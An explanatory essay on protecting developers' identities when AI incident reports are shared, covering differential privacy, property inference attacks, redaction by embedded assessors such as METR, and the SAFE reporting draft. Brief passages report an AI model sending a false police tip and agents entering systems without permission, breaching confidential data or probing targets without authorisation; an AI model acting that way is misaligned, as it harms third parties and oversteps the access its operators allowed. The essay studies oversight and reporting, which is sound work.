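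A contributor has deniability if the published count is consistent with it having given a different answer. If the developers announce that three of the six had a classifier failure, each can tell an outsider that it was one of the three that did not. If they announce that all six did, none can. Deniability is a weaker guarantee than a limit on probabilities, since C could deny having had a failure even if a well-informed reader were 95% sure that it had. It also depends on what the reader knows, because A and B can subtract their own answers from the count, and combining two counts may remove the deniability that each allows on its own. A scheme without ε also lacks the simple rule for adding up the risk from several releases.

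Magrefty, whose linear program showed how much SCRAM's totals could reveal, also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets. The thesis proposes two new methods, whose guarantees draw on differential privacy and on preventing "predicate singling out". An attacker singles out a contributor by finding a description that fits exactly one record, such as "the developer with five classifier failures", more reliably than by guessing.

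Magrefty's integer-binary randomised response turns a whole number into yes-or-no questions and randomises the answers. For instance, C might use the two coins to answer "Did you have three or more failures?" That answer keeps its differential privacy guarantee, at ε = 1.1, but the collector no longer learns whether C had three failures or five. C could answer five such questions, from "one or more" to "five or more", and let the collector estimate its count, but the values of ε would then add up to 5.5 and C would lose most of its protection.

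The other method groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. This preserves the overall pattern and the relative sizes, which may matter more to users than the exact numbers. Grouping is awkward with only six developers. C's five failures are unlike anyone else's, so C might be alone in its cluster. A cluster of D, E and F would have an average of zero, which would reveal as much as a total of zero. Exact averages don't satisfy differential privacy either, because removing one developer can change them with certainty. The collector would have to add noise to them or rely on the weaker guarantee that no developer stands out.

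Both theses offer reasonable responses to a real difficulty, but neither resolves it. When six companies answer a question, each answer is a sixth of the data, so a result that hardly depends on any single answer can't be very informative.

### Noise in written reports

Differential privacy can also apply to text. A program could rewrite C's report with enough randomness to satisfy the definition, though the guarantee again depends on the choice of unit. If the unit is the whole report, then at ε = 1 the program must be at most 2.7 times as likely to produce any given text from C's report as from any other report C might have filed. D could hardly tell from the rewritten report whether the fault lay in a data filter or a password system, so the rewriting would defeat the purpose of sharing the report.

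If the unit is a single word, the program can randomly replace each word with one of similar meaning, and the text may stay readable. But the guarantee then covers only one word at a time. At ε = 1 per word, the total for a 60-word report is ε = 60, which gives the report no meaningful protection. A reader could also work out from a sentence of near-synonyms that C ran its filter before labelling, because that fact is spread over several words.

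A collector could instead train a model on all 40 reports, with noise, and publish synthetic reports that resemble them. Clark and colleagues consider it an open research problem to make synthetic data faithful enough to be useful. A differentially private method also can't pass on a safety warning that only one developer has given. Suppose that only C reported a misplaced filter and that, without C's report, the model would never invent one. The inequality then limits the probability of a synthetic report about a misplaced filter to e^ε × 0, which is 0, or to δ under the looser definition.

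### Private summaries of conversation logs

AI companies have more experience summarising large collections of text. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot, Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group, and a check removes descriptions that contain private information. The system also drops small groups, but it adds no noise and has no ε.

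*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw only the results of the system, now called Anthropic Insights. The threat model in the paper's appendix covers organisations as well as people. One harm it lists is a reader discovering a recognisable company's unannounced product plans. AI developers have a similar fear about incident reports.

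Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results for two weeks. They identified no users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, but a scheme with six developers can't raise its own minimum that way.

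Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a stronger attacker, who plants conversations in the data to make the system reveal someone else's. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations as targets. When the system held about 1,000 conversations and the attacker knew a few facts about the target, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the target conversations and was almost never wrong. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2%. The model that checks for private information flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had leaked a disease.

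Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling dates in advance. This is a fair defence of a system with a vast number of conversations, but it would be weak for a reporting scheme, where every member routinely files reports and knows the deadline.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a version of Clio with differential privacy:

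1. The system converts each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It finds the centres of groups of similar conversations with a method that adds noise.
3. It estimates the size of each group, again with noise, and skips those that seem too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations, and the system keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.
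5. A model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step is never given the conversations, so its summary can't reveal more about them than the noisy keywords do. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the noise degraded the summaries by checking how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. They used a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first column of the table gives the sum of the ε values for the separate steps.

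| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of these privacy settings to 300 at the strongest. An AI judge preferred the private summaries to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords made them more concise. But the judge scored both kinds below 1.4 out of 5 on average for how well they summarised the conversations, so its preference is weak evidence of how useful they are.

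Even weak noise seems to make attacks less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the diseases they extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Both ε values are far too high to provide much formal protection, so these results from one attack don't rule out a better one.

Urania protects a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations to future work. If the six developers used it at its strongest setting, with a total ε of 5 for one report, C's five reports on classifier failures would have a combined ε of 25. The 40 reports would also be far too few, since a typical group in the ordinary system that Liu and colleagues used for comparison held about 150 conversations.

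## Facts about a developer's practices that differential privacy does not hide

Even if noise protects every report a developer files, a reader may learn something sensitive from the pattern across them. An editor can delete the date on which C retrained its classifier, because that secret is in a single record. The share of C's reports that list training data as the cause is a dataset-level secret, and removing any one of the eight would barely change it.

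C's share is five in eight, or 63%, compared with 14% for A and 11% for B. A competitor that wants to know where C's training process is weak may care more about this share than about any one report.

### Why the noise cancels out

Suppose C gives the other developers a table of its own reports by cause, with enough noise to protect any single report at ε = 1. The count of five will usually appear as a number between 2 and 8, so readers who know that C filed eight reports will usually calculate a share of at least 25%, still well above the shares for A and B.

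The secret becomes easier to infer as the file grows. If C had 80 reports and 50 of them listed training data as the cause, the noise would not increase, and the published share would usually fall between 59% and 66%. Each report would have the same protection as in the smaller file.

C could instead use the two-coin method to add noise to the cause stated in each report. With 80 reports, about 45 would then blame training data. A reader who knew the method could work back from that to the true count of 50. The typical error would be about 10 percentage points with 80 reports but only about 1 point with 8,000.

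Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, explain that this happens whenever the noise averages to zero, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. Their examples include a cloud company that shares records of its computers' performance but doesn't want to reveal what proportion of its servers are of each type.

Deleting the sensitive field doesn't solve the problem either. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) points out that related fields still leak the information. If C removed the cause from every report, readers could still count how many repairs involved new training data.

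### Property inference attacks

In a property inference attack, someone estimates a fact about a whole dataset from something made with it, such as a trained model. C might face one if it used its reports to train an assistant that helps engineers diagnose faults, then let other developers use the assistant.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, trained three small language models on conversations between patients and doctors. They then tried to recover the share of female patients in two ways:

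- **Counting generated text.** The attacker gives the model the opening line of a conversation, collects thousands of continuations, has another model label each patient's sex and counts the labels.
- **Comparing word frequencies.** The attacker obtains similar conversations and trains 35 to 42 models on sets with known shares of women. The attacker records how often each model uses words such as "her" and "ovaries", works out how these frequencies vary with the share of women, and applies the result to the target model.

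Counting worked well on models that had learned to produce whole conversations, with average errors of 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. It could miss by up to 47 points on models that had learned to produce only the doctor's answers, because the patient's sex mostly shows in the questions. Word frequencies worked better on those models, with errors of 7 to 22 points. C's assistant would state causes in its answers, so an attacker who wanted C's share of training-data faults would probably have the easier task.

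Training a model with differential privacy may not hide the overall makeup of its training data. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) describes attacks on small classifiers trained on census data, in which the attacker had to decide which of two sex ratios the data had. Without differential privacy, the attacker was right 82.5% of the time on average. The attacker did worse when the owner trained the classifiers with differential privacy and the attacker trained practice models without it. When the attacker used the same privacy settings as the owner, the attacker's accuracy rose to 86.4% at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, the setting meant to give stronger protection.

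In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) try a different defence. They train the finished model further until the text it generates shows a share the owner has chosen, such as a public average. This made both kinds of attack less successful, but the researchers see no reason to expect one defence to mislead every attacker, because different attacks estimate the share in different ways.

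### Protecting a whole developer

Developer-level differential privacy does limit what readers can learn about C's share from pooled data, but it requires noise nearly as large as the pooled total of eight classifier failures.

This protection needs data pooled from several developers. When C releases its own file, C is the only unit in the data, so noise that hides C's contribution hides nearly everything. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, tested a similar case by releasing five statistics, such as average age and the number of women, about groups of 100 people from the 1994 US census. When they protected all 100 people as one unit at ε = 1, the combined error was about 1,540, although none of the true figures could be much above 100.

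Developer-level protection of pooled reports doesn't prevent people from applying a general finding to C. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease, which tells readers something about anyone they know to be a smoker. If the pooled reports showed that developers who buy translated data have more classifier failures, anyone who knew that C buys it could infer that C probably has more failures too, even if C had filed no reports.

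### Frameworks that start from the secret

Researchers have proposed other definitions of privacy that protect facts about a whole dataset. The dataset's owner chooses which fact to protect, and the method must make the possible values of that fact hard to tell apart or hard to guess.

The most general is Pufferfish, which *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes as a generalisation of differential privacy. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the owner supplies three things: a list of possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that readers must not be able to tell apart, and a set of assumptions about how the data arose. A method M then has to satisfy this inequality for every listed pair, sᵢ and sⱼ, in both directions:

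Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sⱼ, θ] + δ

X is the data, T is any set of possible results and θ is any of the assumed ways in which the data could have arisen. C might choose the pair "at least half our reports blame training data" and "fewer than half do". With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a competitor that initially thought the two equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either. But the guarantee holds only if one of C's assumptions about how its data arose is correct.

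The table compares Pufferfish with four narrower frameworks.

| Framework | What it protects | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | Any pairs of facts that the owner lists | A set of assumptions that includes the real source of the data |
| Attribute privacy | A property of one sensitive field, or the underlying rate that produced it | Independent records; the fast method also needs data that roughly follow a bell curve |
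| Distribution privacy | Which of two possible distributions the data came from | An expert who can model the data for each possible value of the secret |
| Summary statistic privacy | A statistic, such as an average, to within a chosen margin | Knowledge of what attackers already believe; a single secret |
| Statistic maximal leakage | One statistic, whatever attackers already believe | A secret named in advance, with a finite number of possible values |

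Attribute privacy distinguishes facts about a particular dataset from facts about the process that produced it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that doesn't mind people knowing how common a disease is but wants to hide the share of its own patients who have it. C might want to protect this quarter's figure of five reports in eight, or its long-run tendency to have faults of this kind. The two can differ a lot when there are few reports. If the long-run rate were 40%, C would still have at least five such reports out of eight about 17% of the time.

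Chen and Ohrimenko's experiment tested distribution privacy. An attacker had to decide whether 45% or 55% of the 100 people earned more than $50,000, and was right 75% of the time when the five statistics were exact. With noise designed for this secret at ε = 0.1, the attacker did little better than chance, but the noise also made the statistics nearly useless. Even at the weaker privacy setting of ε = 0.2, the combined error was between 70 and 177, depending on the version. At ε = 1 it was 13 to 35, far below the 1,540 for protecting the whole group but still large for figures of this size.

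### Moving an average

Summary statistic privacy measures how often an attacker could guess the secret to within a chosen margin. The main method Lin and colleagues propose, quantisation, divides the possible values into bins and publishes the midpoint of the bin that contains the true value.

In an invented example, C wants to share how long it took to fix each fault but hide its average, which is 12 days. Readers initially think any average from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. C divides this range into two bins, 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, and adds 13 days to every figure, which moves the average to 25, the midpoint of the lower bin. A reader who knows the method learns only that the true average is below 50 days, and has a 20% chance of guessing it to within five days. Analysts can still see that one fault took ten days longer to fix than another, but not whether C is fast or slow.

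Lin and colleagues also prove that the owner can't avoid distorting the data. If no attacker may have a probability above P of guessing an average to within a margin m, the distortion in the worst case must be greater than:

(⌈1/P⌉ − 1) × m

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With P at 20% and m at five days, the distortion must exceed 20 days. C's bins can change the figures by up to 25 days, so no other method could distort them much less.

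The protection depends on what readers knew beforehand. A competitor that had already heard that C fixes most faults within two weeks would learn nothing from the bins, but it would already have that information. Repeated releases are also a problem because this framework has no simple rule for how quickly the risk adds up.

### How much a guess can improve

Statistic maximal leakage removes the need to know what attackers believe. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, define it as:

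L = max ln(probability of a correct guess after the release ÷ probability of the best guess before it)

The maximum covers every possible starting belief and every attack. Rearranging the definition gives a limit on the attacker's success:

probability after ≤ e^L × probability before

If B has a 0.2 chance of guessing C's count before the release and the leakage is at most 1, B's chance afterwards is at most 0.2 × 2.718, or about 0.54. Leakage adds up across releases. After a second release with the same limit, the total could reach 2, and the formula would give a maximum of 0.2 × 7.39, or about 1.48. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee would no longer protect C.

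For quantisation, the leakage is the natural logarithm of the number of bins. C's count of training-data reports could be any of nine values, from 0 to 8. If C sorts them into three bins (0–2, 3–5 and 6–8), the leakage is ln 3, or about 1.1. C would release a file in which four of the eight reports give training data as the cause, because 4 is the middle of the 3–5 bin. A competitor that had thought all nine counts equally likely would improve its chance of guessing the right count from one in nine to one in three.

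That may not be enough for C. The competitor would also know that the count is at least three, so the share is at least 38%, far higher than at A or B. The measure is about guesses of the exact value, but a competitor may only want to know whether C has an unusual number of these faults.

### QuanText: changing the proportions in written reports

Wang, Lin and Fanti designed that measure and its first methods for tables. The same team later extended the approach to text. The method that Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, describe takes a private collection of texts and produces a rewritten collection with different proportions:

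1. The owner lists the features that the new collection should represent, such as topic and sentiment. The program uses similar public texts to estimate how these features depend on one another.
2. It generates a set of candidate distributions that are far apart. If C listed only the cause of each fault, training data might account for 30% of reports in one candidate, 55% in another and 80% in a third.
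3. It finds the candidates nearest to the real distribution and picks one of them at random.
4. It draws a target set of features for each text from that candidate, then matches texts to targets so that few features have to change.
5. A language model picks out phrases in each text that suit the target and rewrites the text around them.

A positive tweet about climate change may therefore become a negative one that keeps phrases such as "clean energy".

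The team tested QuanText on 3,000 tweets about five political topics and on sets of 600 conversations between patients and doctors. The secrets included the share of tweets that supported a position, the share of female patients and the shares of patients with certain diagnoses. For comparison, the team also released the original texts, a random half of them, and synthetic texts from two differentially private methods, with ε from 1 to 4. The attacker used a language model to label every released text, then counted the labels.

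Releasing the originals or a random half let the attacker estimate the share almost exactly. The differentially private methods protected it little better at any value of ε. With QuanText, the attacker's average error rose from about 1 percentage point to 10 as the ratio of all candidates to those near enough to be chosen fell from 12 to 2. Over the same range, the team's utility score, which measures how closely the released texts resemble the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.85 to 0.77. At ratios of 8 or less, QuanText beat both differentially private methods on privacy and utility.

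An error of 10 points may hide a hospital's share of female patients, but it wouldn't hide much about C. A competitor would see a share of roughly 53% or 73% instead of 63%, and C would still stand out. The error could be larger in a file of eight reports, but a larger error would also make the file less useful.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The team proves that:

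leakage ≤ n × ln(γ/k) + ln l

Here γ is the number of candidates, k is the number near enough to be chosen, and n is the number of separate distributions the program has to choose. The last term, l, measures how much a text's content affects its style.

The program chooses only one distribution for the medical conversations. If style reveals nothing, the release at the strongest setting, γ/k = 2, can at most double the attacker's chance of success, from 0.2 to 0.4. The tweets need 11 distributions: one for topic, then one for stance and one for sentiment within each of the five topics. The limit is then 2¹¹, or 2,048, times the attacker's initial chance, and a limit that high offers no protection against someone who starts at 0.2.

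The proof also needs ideal conditions. The language model must give every text exactly the features assigned to it, the phrases it keeps must not reveal the secret in some other way, and the features on the owner's list must fully determine the secret. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how to estimate l for real texts, so they rely on the attack to compare methods.

### When the secret is what analysts want to know

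These methods protect a proportion by distorting it, but safety analysts may want the true one. If most of C's faults come from changes in training data, C should probably test those changes more carefully, and an analyst looking at the distorted file might not notice that pattern. Better engineering won't remove this conflict, because Lin and colleagues' proof applies to any method.

The usual reply is that a dataset's owner can choose which statistics to distort. Huang and colleagues, in their work on attacks, argue that only a few properties of a dataset are normally confidential, and that these often have little to do with its purpose. For example, a company can hide its customers' incomes and still train a model to answer their questions.

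Wang, Lin and Fanti found some support for this in census data. They used quantisation to hide the difference between the shares of white and non-white people with high incomes, then trained a model on the altered data to predict who had a high income. Reducing the leakage to zero lowered the model's score from 0.89 to about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They think the model remained useful because the hidden difference was only loosely related to the prediction task.

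C could benefit in the same way if it wanted to hide how many of its faults affected banks, because that number would reveal who its customers are. An analyst studying the causes of faults wouldn't need the number. But if most of the faults at banks came from training data, a reader could use the causes to estimate it. QuanText would have to change the causes too, which would make the analyst's results less accurate.

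The reply fails completely when the fact a developer wants to hide is the one the analyst wants to measure. Here that fact is C's share of training-data faults, so no single public version of the file can satisfy both C and the analyst.

QuanText could also send D's engineers looking in the wrong place, because it would have to give two reports a false cause to reduce C's share from five in eight to three in eight.

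C could avoid false causes by publishing only some of its reports. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* describes a similar defence for training data, in which the owner removes records until the share with the sensitive property matches some other value. This can almost eliminate the risk if the owner knows which property to hide. C could publish one of its five training-data reports and all three of its other reports. Training-data reports would then make up 25% of those published, close to the 20% for all six developers. Every published report would be accurate, but the one about the filter might be among the four that C withheld. Anyone who knew that C had filed eight reports would also realise that half were missing.

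The conflict is less serious if the analyst wants to know how common these faults are across all six developers. The answer, 8 in 40, is a different fact from C's 5 in 8. Changing C's count to three would lower the overall rate from 20% to 15% and mislead the analyst unnecessarily. The developers could instead use secure computation to add up their true counts, although C would still have to consider what its competitors could work out from the total.

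## Deciding what each recipient may see and testing a release

No single version of C's file can suit every reader, so a scheme can prepare several and decide who gets each one. Someone checking C's account of a fault needs C's name and logs. An engineer at D needs the cause and the repair, while the public mostly needs to know how common such faults are.

### Three versions of C's report

In the invented example, C might send its full report on the mixed-language fault to an outside assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or to a regulator with a similar duty. C and the assessor then write a technical note for the other five developers. The note describes the misplaced filter, the missing tests and the repair, but omits the model, the supplier, the dates and the languages. Once a year, the assessor publishes totals by cause.

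| Version (invented) | Recipient | Diagnostic tasks that survive | Who could still expose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Assessor or regulator | All four, on C's own system | A hacker or dishonest employee at the recipient |
| Technical note | Other developers | All four, on their own systems | An engineer at B who recognises C's methods |
| Yearly totals | The public | None | A developer that subtracts its own figures |

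The full report would do the most damage if it leaked. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described its six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

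In return for this risk, C gets an assessor who can compare the note with the original and confirm to the other developers that the edited note still describes the same cause. The assessor can also pass on D's questions months later without telling D who receives them.

The note still reveals two of C's internal practices, but C has abandoned both and can probably accept that. If C still ran its filter before labelling, it might insist on vaguer wording, which could leave D searching for weeks. The assessor should probably refuse the vaguer wording when the same fault could cause serious harm elsewhere. The assessor should also send the note as soon as it is ready rather than hold it for the yearly totals.

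The quarterly total of eight classifier failures is harder to release. It fails the p% rule at p = 25, and enough noise to hide everything C filed would be nearly as large as the total. The assessor could withhold the total and wait for more reports. If D, E and F each report one such failure later in the year and no one else reports any, the total becomes 11. Removing C's five and A's two then leaves four, well above the 1.25 the rule requires. The assessor can publish the 11, although A can still subtract its own two and conclude that C had at most nine.

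If each developer had its own assessor, no organisation would hold all the reports, and the assessors could compute the totals by secret sharing. But few organisations can do this work, and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Naming the developer and withholding the evidence

Under those agreements, by contrast, readers know who the developer is but may not see the evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

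EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

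Redaction rights of this kind can remove much of a report's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 to provide the unredacted report, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

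Under its earlier terms, Anthropic had more power over publication but used it less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let the company veto publication or redact any part of the review, and the company redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only a risk report that Anthropic had written itself, whereas the later team saw internal measurements and interviewed staff. An assessor with deeper access has more to tell the public, and the company will want to remove more of it.

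One episode suggests why a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions and was free to mention it.

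An embedded assessor at C could similarly report that a change in training data had weakened C's classifier and that the repair worked. The public would know which company was responsible. But if C redacted the filter, D would have nothing to check, so this arrangement can't replace the technical note.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to combining the two. METR wrote a private report for each of four developers, the developers approved the non-public facts that could be published, and METR then wrote one public report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. It intends to repeat this periodically instead of tying it to model releases. A fixed schedule would also suit an anonymous scheme, because readers could no longer use a note's date to guess whose launch had gone wrong.

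A scheme could also have the assessor review the redactions. In March, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk against four criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with its stated reasons. If C's assessor attached a similar statement to the note, D would at least know whether the missing details mattered.

### Four tests before release

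In a motivated-intruder test, someone with time, skill and a motive but no inside knowledge tries to identify the source. AI agents with web search can now do this cheaply, and the best identified nearly half the speakers in AgentDoxx's artificial interviews. The assessor should run the agents, like the redaction tools, on its own computers and have them search a stored copy of public material, so that the note doesn't leak.

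The number of correct answers can be misleading. Suppose an agent receives edited notes on all 40 reports and a list of the six developers. If it answered "A" every time, it would be right 14 times without finding any clues, because A filed 14 of the reports. The assessor should compare how often the agent names C for C's notes with how often it names C for everyone else's.

Suppose the agent names C for four of C's eight notes (50%) and for four of the other 32 (12.5%). An answer of C is then a clue of strength 4, which raises C's probability from 17% to 44% if all six developers were equally likely at the start. Eight notes are a small sample, so even if the agent named C for none of them, its true success rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Running it again on the same notes wouldn't help much, because they would contain the same clues.

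An agent with a search engine lacks the knowledge B's engineers have, so the second test needs someone with a contributor's knowledge. B's staff can't do it because they would read the note before anyone had cleared it. A former B engineer could do it under a confidentiality agreement, although their knowledge would gradually go out of date. The assessor would ask the tester to rank the other five developers and explain the ranking. The explanation is more useful than the ranking because it may point to a phrase the editor can change.

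Software can run the same test on the totals. For each of the other five developers, and each of the ten pairs they could form, it calculates the range of possible values for C's count. This can catch remarks that seem harmless. Suppose the assessor announces the yearly total of 11 and adds that all six developers had at least one failure. A knows that it had two, so the other five had nine between them. B, D, E and F had at least one each, so C had at most five, which is its actual count. Without the remark, A could only have worked out that C had at most nine.

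The third test compares the release with everything already published. Suppose clues in one note leave A, C and E as candidates, and a later note with the same code for the model leaves B, C and F. Each note looks safe alone, but only C fits both. Using a new code for every note would stop readers from linking them this way, but it would also hide repeated faults in one model. The assessor also has to check what other people have released, including C's own announcements, state reports and the public findings of embedded assessors.

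The last test is whether the note still helps engineers find the fault. Someone who has read C's original can't judge this fairly because they already know the answer. The assessor could build a small practice system with the same misplaced filter and give it to eight engineers who have never heard of the fault. Four would get the note, and the other four would get only a warning that a classifier had trouble with some languages. If all four engineers with the note find the filter within a day and none of the others do, the note has probably helped. If the note made no difference, the chance of all four successes falling in the group that had it would be 1 in 70.

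The engineers should also examine a practice system without the fault, in case they blame the filter just because the note mentions one. Each engineer then writes down the cause, and the assessor compares the answers with C's original. This comparison would reveal if a rewriting tool had changed the filter mistake into a labelling mistake.

A day's work from eight engineers is a lot for one report out of 40. The assessor could reserve the engineers for the most dangerous faults and use AI agents for the rest. A comparison group matters even more with agents, because a capable agent may find the filter without any note.

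### How long a pass lasts

If C's note passes the first three tests, the attackers who tried to trace it failed with the tools they had and the information that was public that day. Unlike differential privacy, the tests set no limit on what a better-informed attacker could learn.

The test result can go out of date quickly. A new model may connect clues that the old one missed. C may publish a system card that describes its new mixed-language tests, or one of its engineers may take a job at B. The assessor should repeat the tests when stronger agents appear or when C publishes something relevant. The assessor can't take the note back from people who have read it, but it can warn C and be more careful with the next release.

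Once the other developers have checked their filters, they gain little by keeping the note, while the chance of someone tracing it to C continues to grow. The assessor could then remove it from the shared library, which would at least keep it from people who join those companies later.

### The dispute over anonymity

Developers worry about liability and antitrust law as well as about losing secrets. Antitrust law restricts what rivals may tell one another because they could use the information to coordinate. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing system to comply with antitrust rules. An unsigned note about a past fault, sent through an outside assessor, probably carries less risk than a meeting between rival engineers, though lawyers would have to judge the details.

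Anonymity protects less against liability, because a court could order the assessor to hand over its copy. Hiding C's name from D also doesn't address the Forum's concern that voluntary sharing might trigger a legal duty to report. That concern calls for a carefully written law.

Critics object to both hidden names and hidden evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine its overseers. An assessor therefore can't simply certify that a company is safe, as an auditor might certify its accounts. Other researchers need to see and debate the evidence.

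Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't make its authority any harder to revoke. In that respect, a regulator with legal powers would be a better recipient of C's full report, though C would probably be less frank with it.

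The standard defence of redaction is that the evidence would help competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for methods of speeding up research but much weaker for C's filter, because a rival that learns to avoid the mistake gets a safer classifier and probably not a faster research programme.

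Some people need to know the developer's name, regardless of how competitors might use it. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. An anonymous note to other developers would not have helped the officers who received the tip.

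Customers might also want to know that C had five of the year's 11 classifier failures. But publishing such a ranking would discourage reporting and might punish C for looking harder than its rivals. Anonymity seems defensible when a developer repairs a fault before it hurts anyone, as long as an assessor or regulator knows who the developer is and can check the repair. It is much harder to defend once the fault has harmed people outside the company.

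### The SAFE draft

The Linux Foundation's SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) plan would combine confidential reports with some public ones. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published it for comment on August 4, 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report certain near misses, as well as cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. A company could not excuse itself by saying that the agent had believed it was in a simulation.

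The draft sets several deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours if a customer's data has credibly been exposed.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on the repair within 90 days.

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the root cause. SAFE partly avoids this by asking for the repair later. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 30-day report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", which leaves companies considerable room to withhold details.

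SAFE members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and records of what the agent did. These are among the most revealing documents a developer has, so they should appear only in the full version. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation reporting system, and compared the software that watches an agent to a flight recorder. But NASA protects anonymity by returning the reporter's name and destroying the original report, whereas investigators use flight recorders after accidents, when everyone knows the airline. SAFE would keep the evidence, so a developer's anonymity would depend on who held it.

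The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. Under that rule, a company presumably couldn't veto a finding about itself, which would make SAFE more independent than an assessor whose client decides what is confidential.

SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company from certain penalties if it reported. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had still been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft. SAFE also focuses on what agents do, so it might not cover C's mixed-language fault unless the fault counted as a near miss.

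### Federal reporting and GovAI's proposals

The US federal government is building a separate channel. In October, according to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA came out the next day and includes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. As of early November, the disclosure process was still unfinished.

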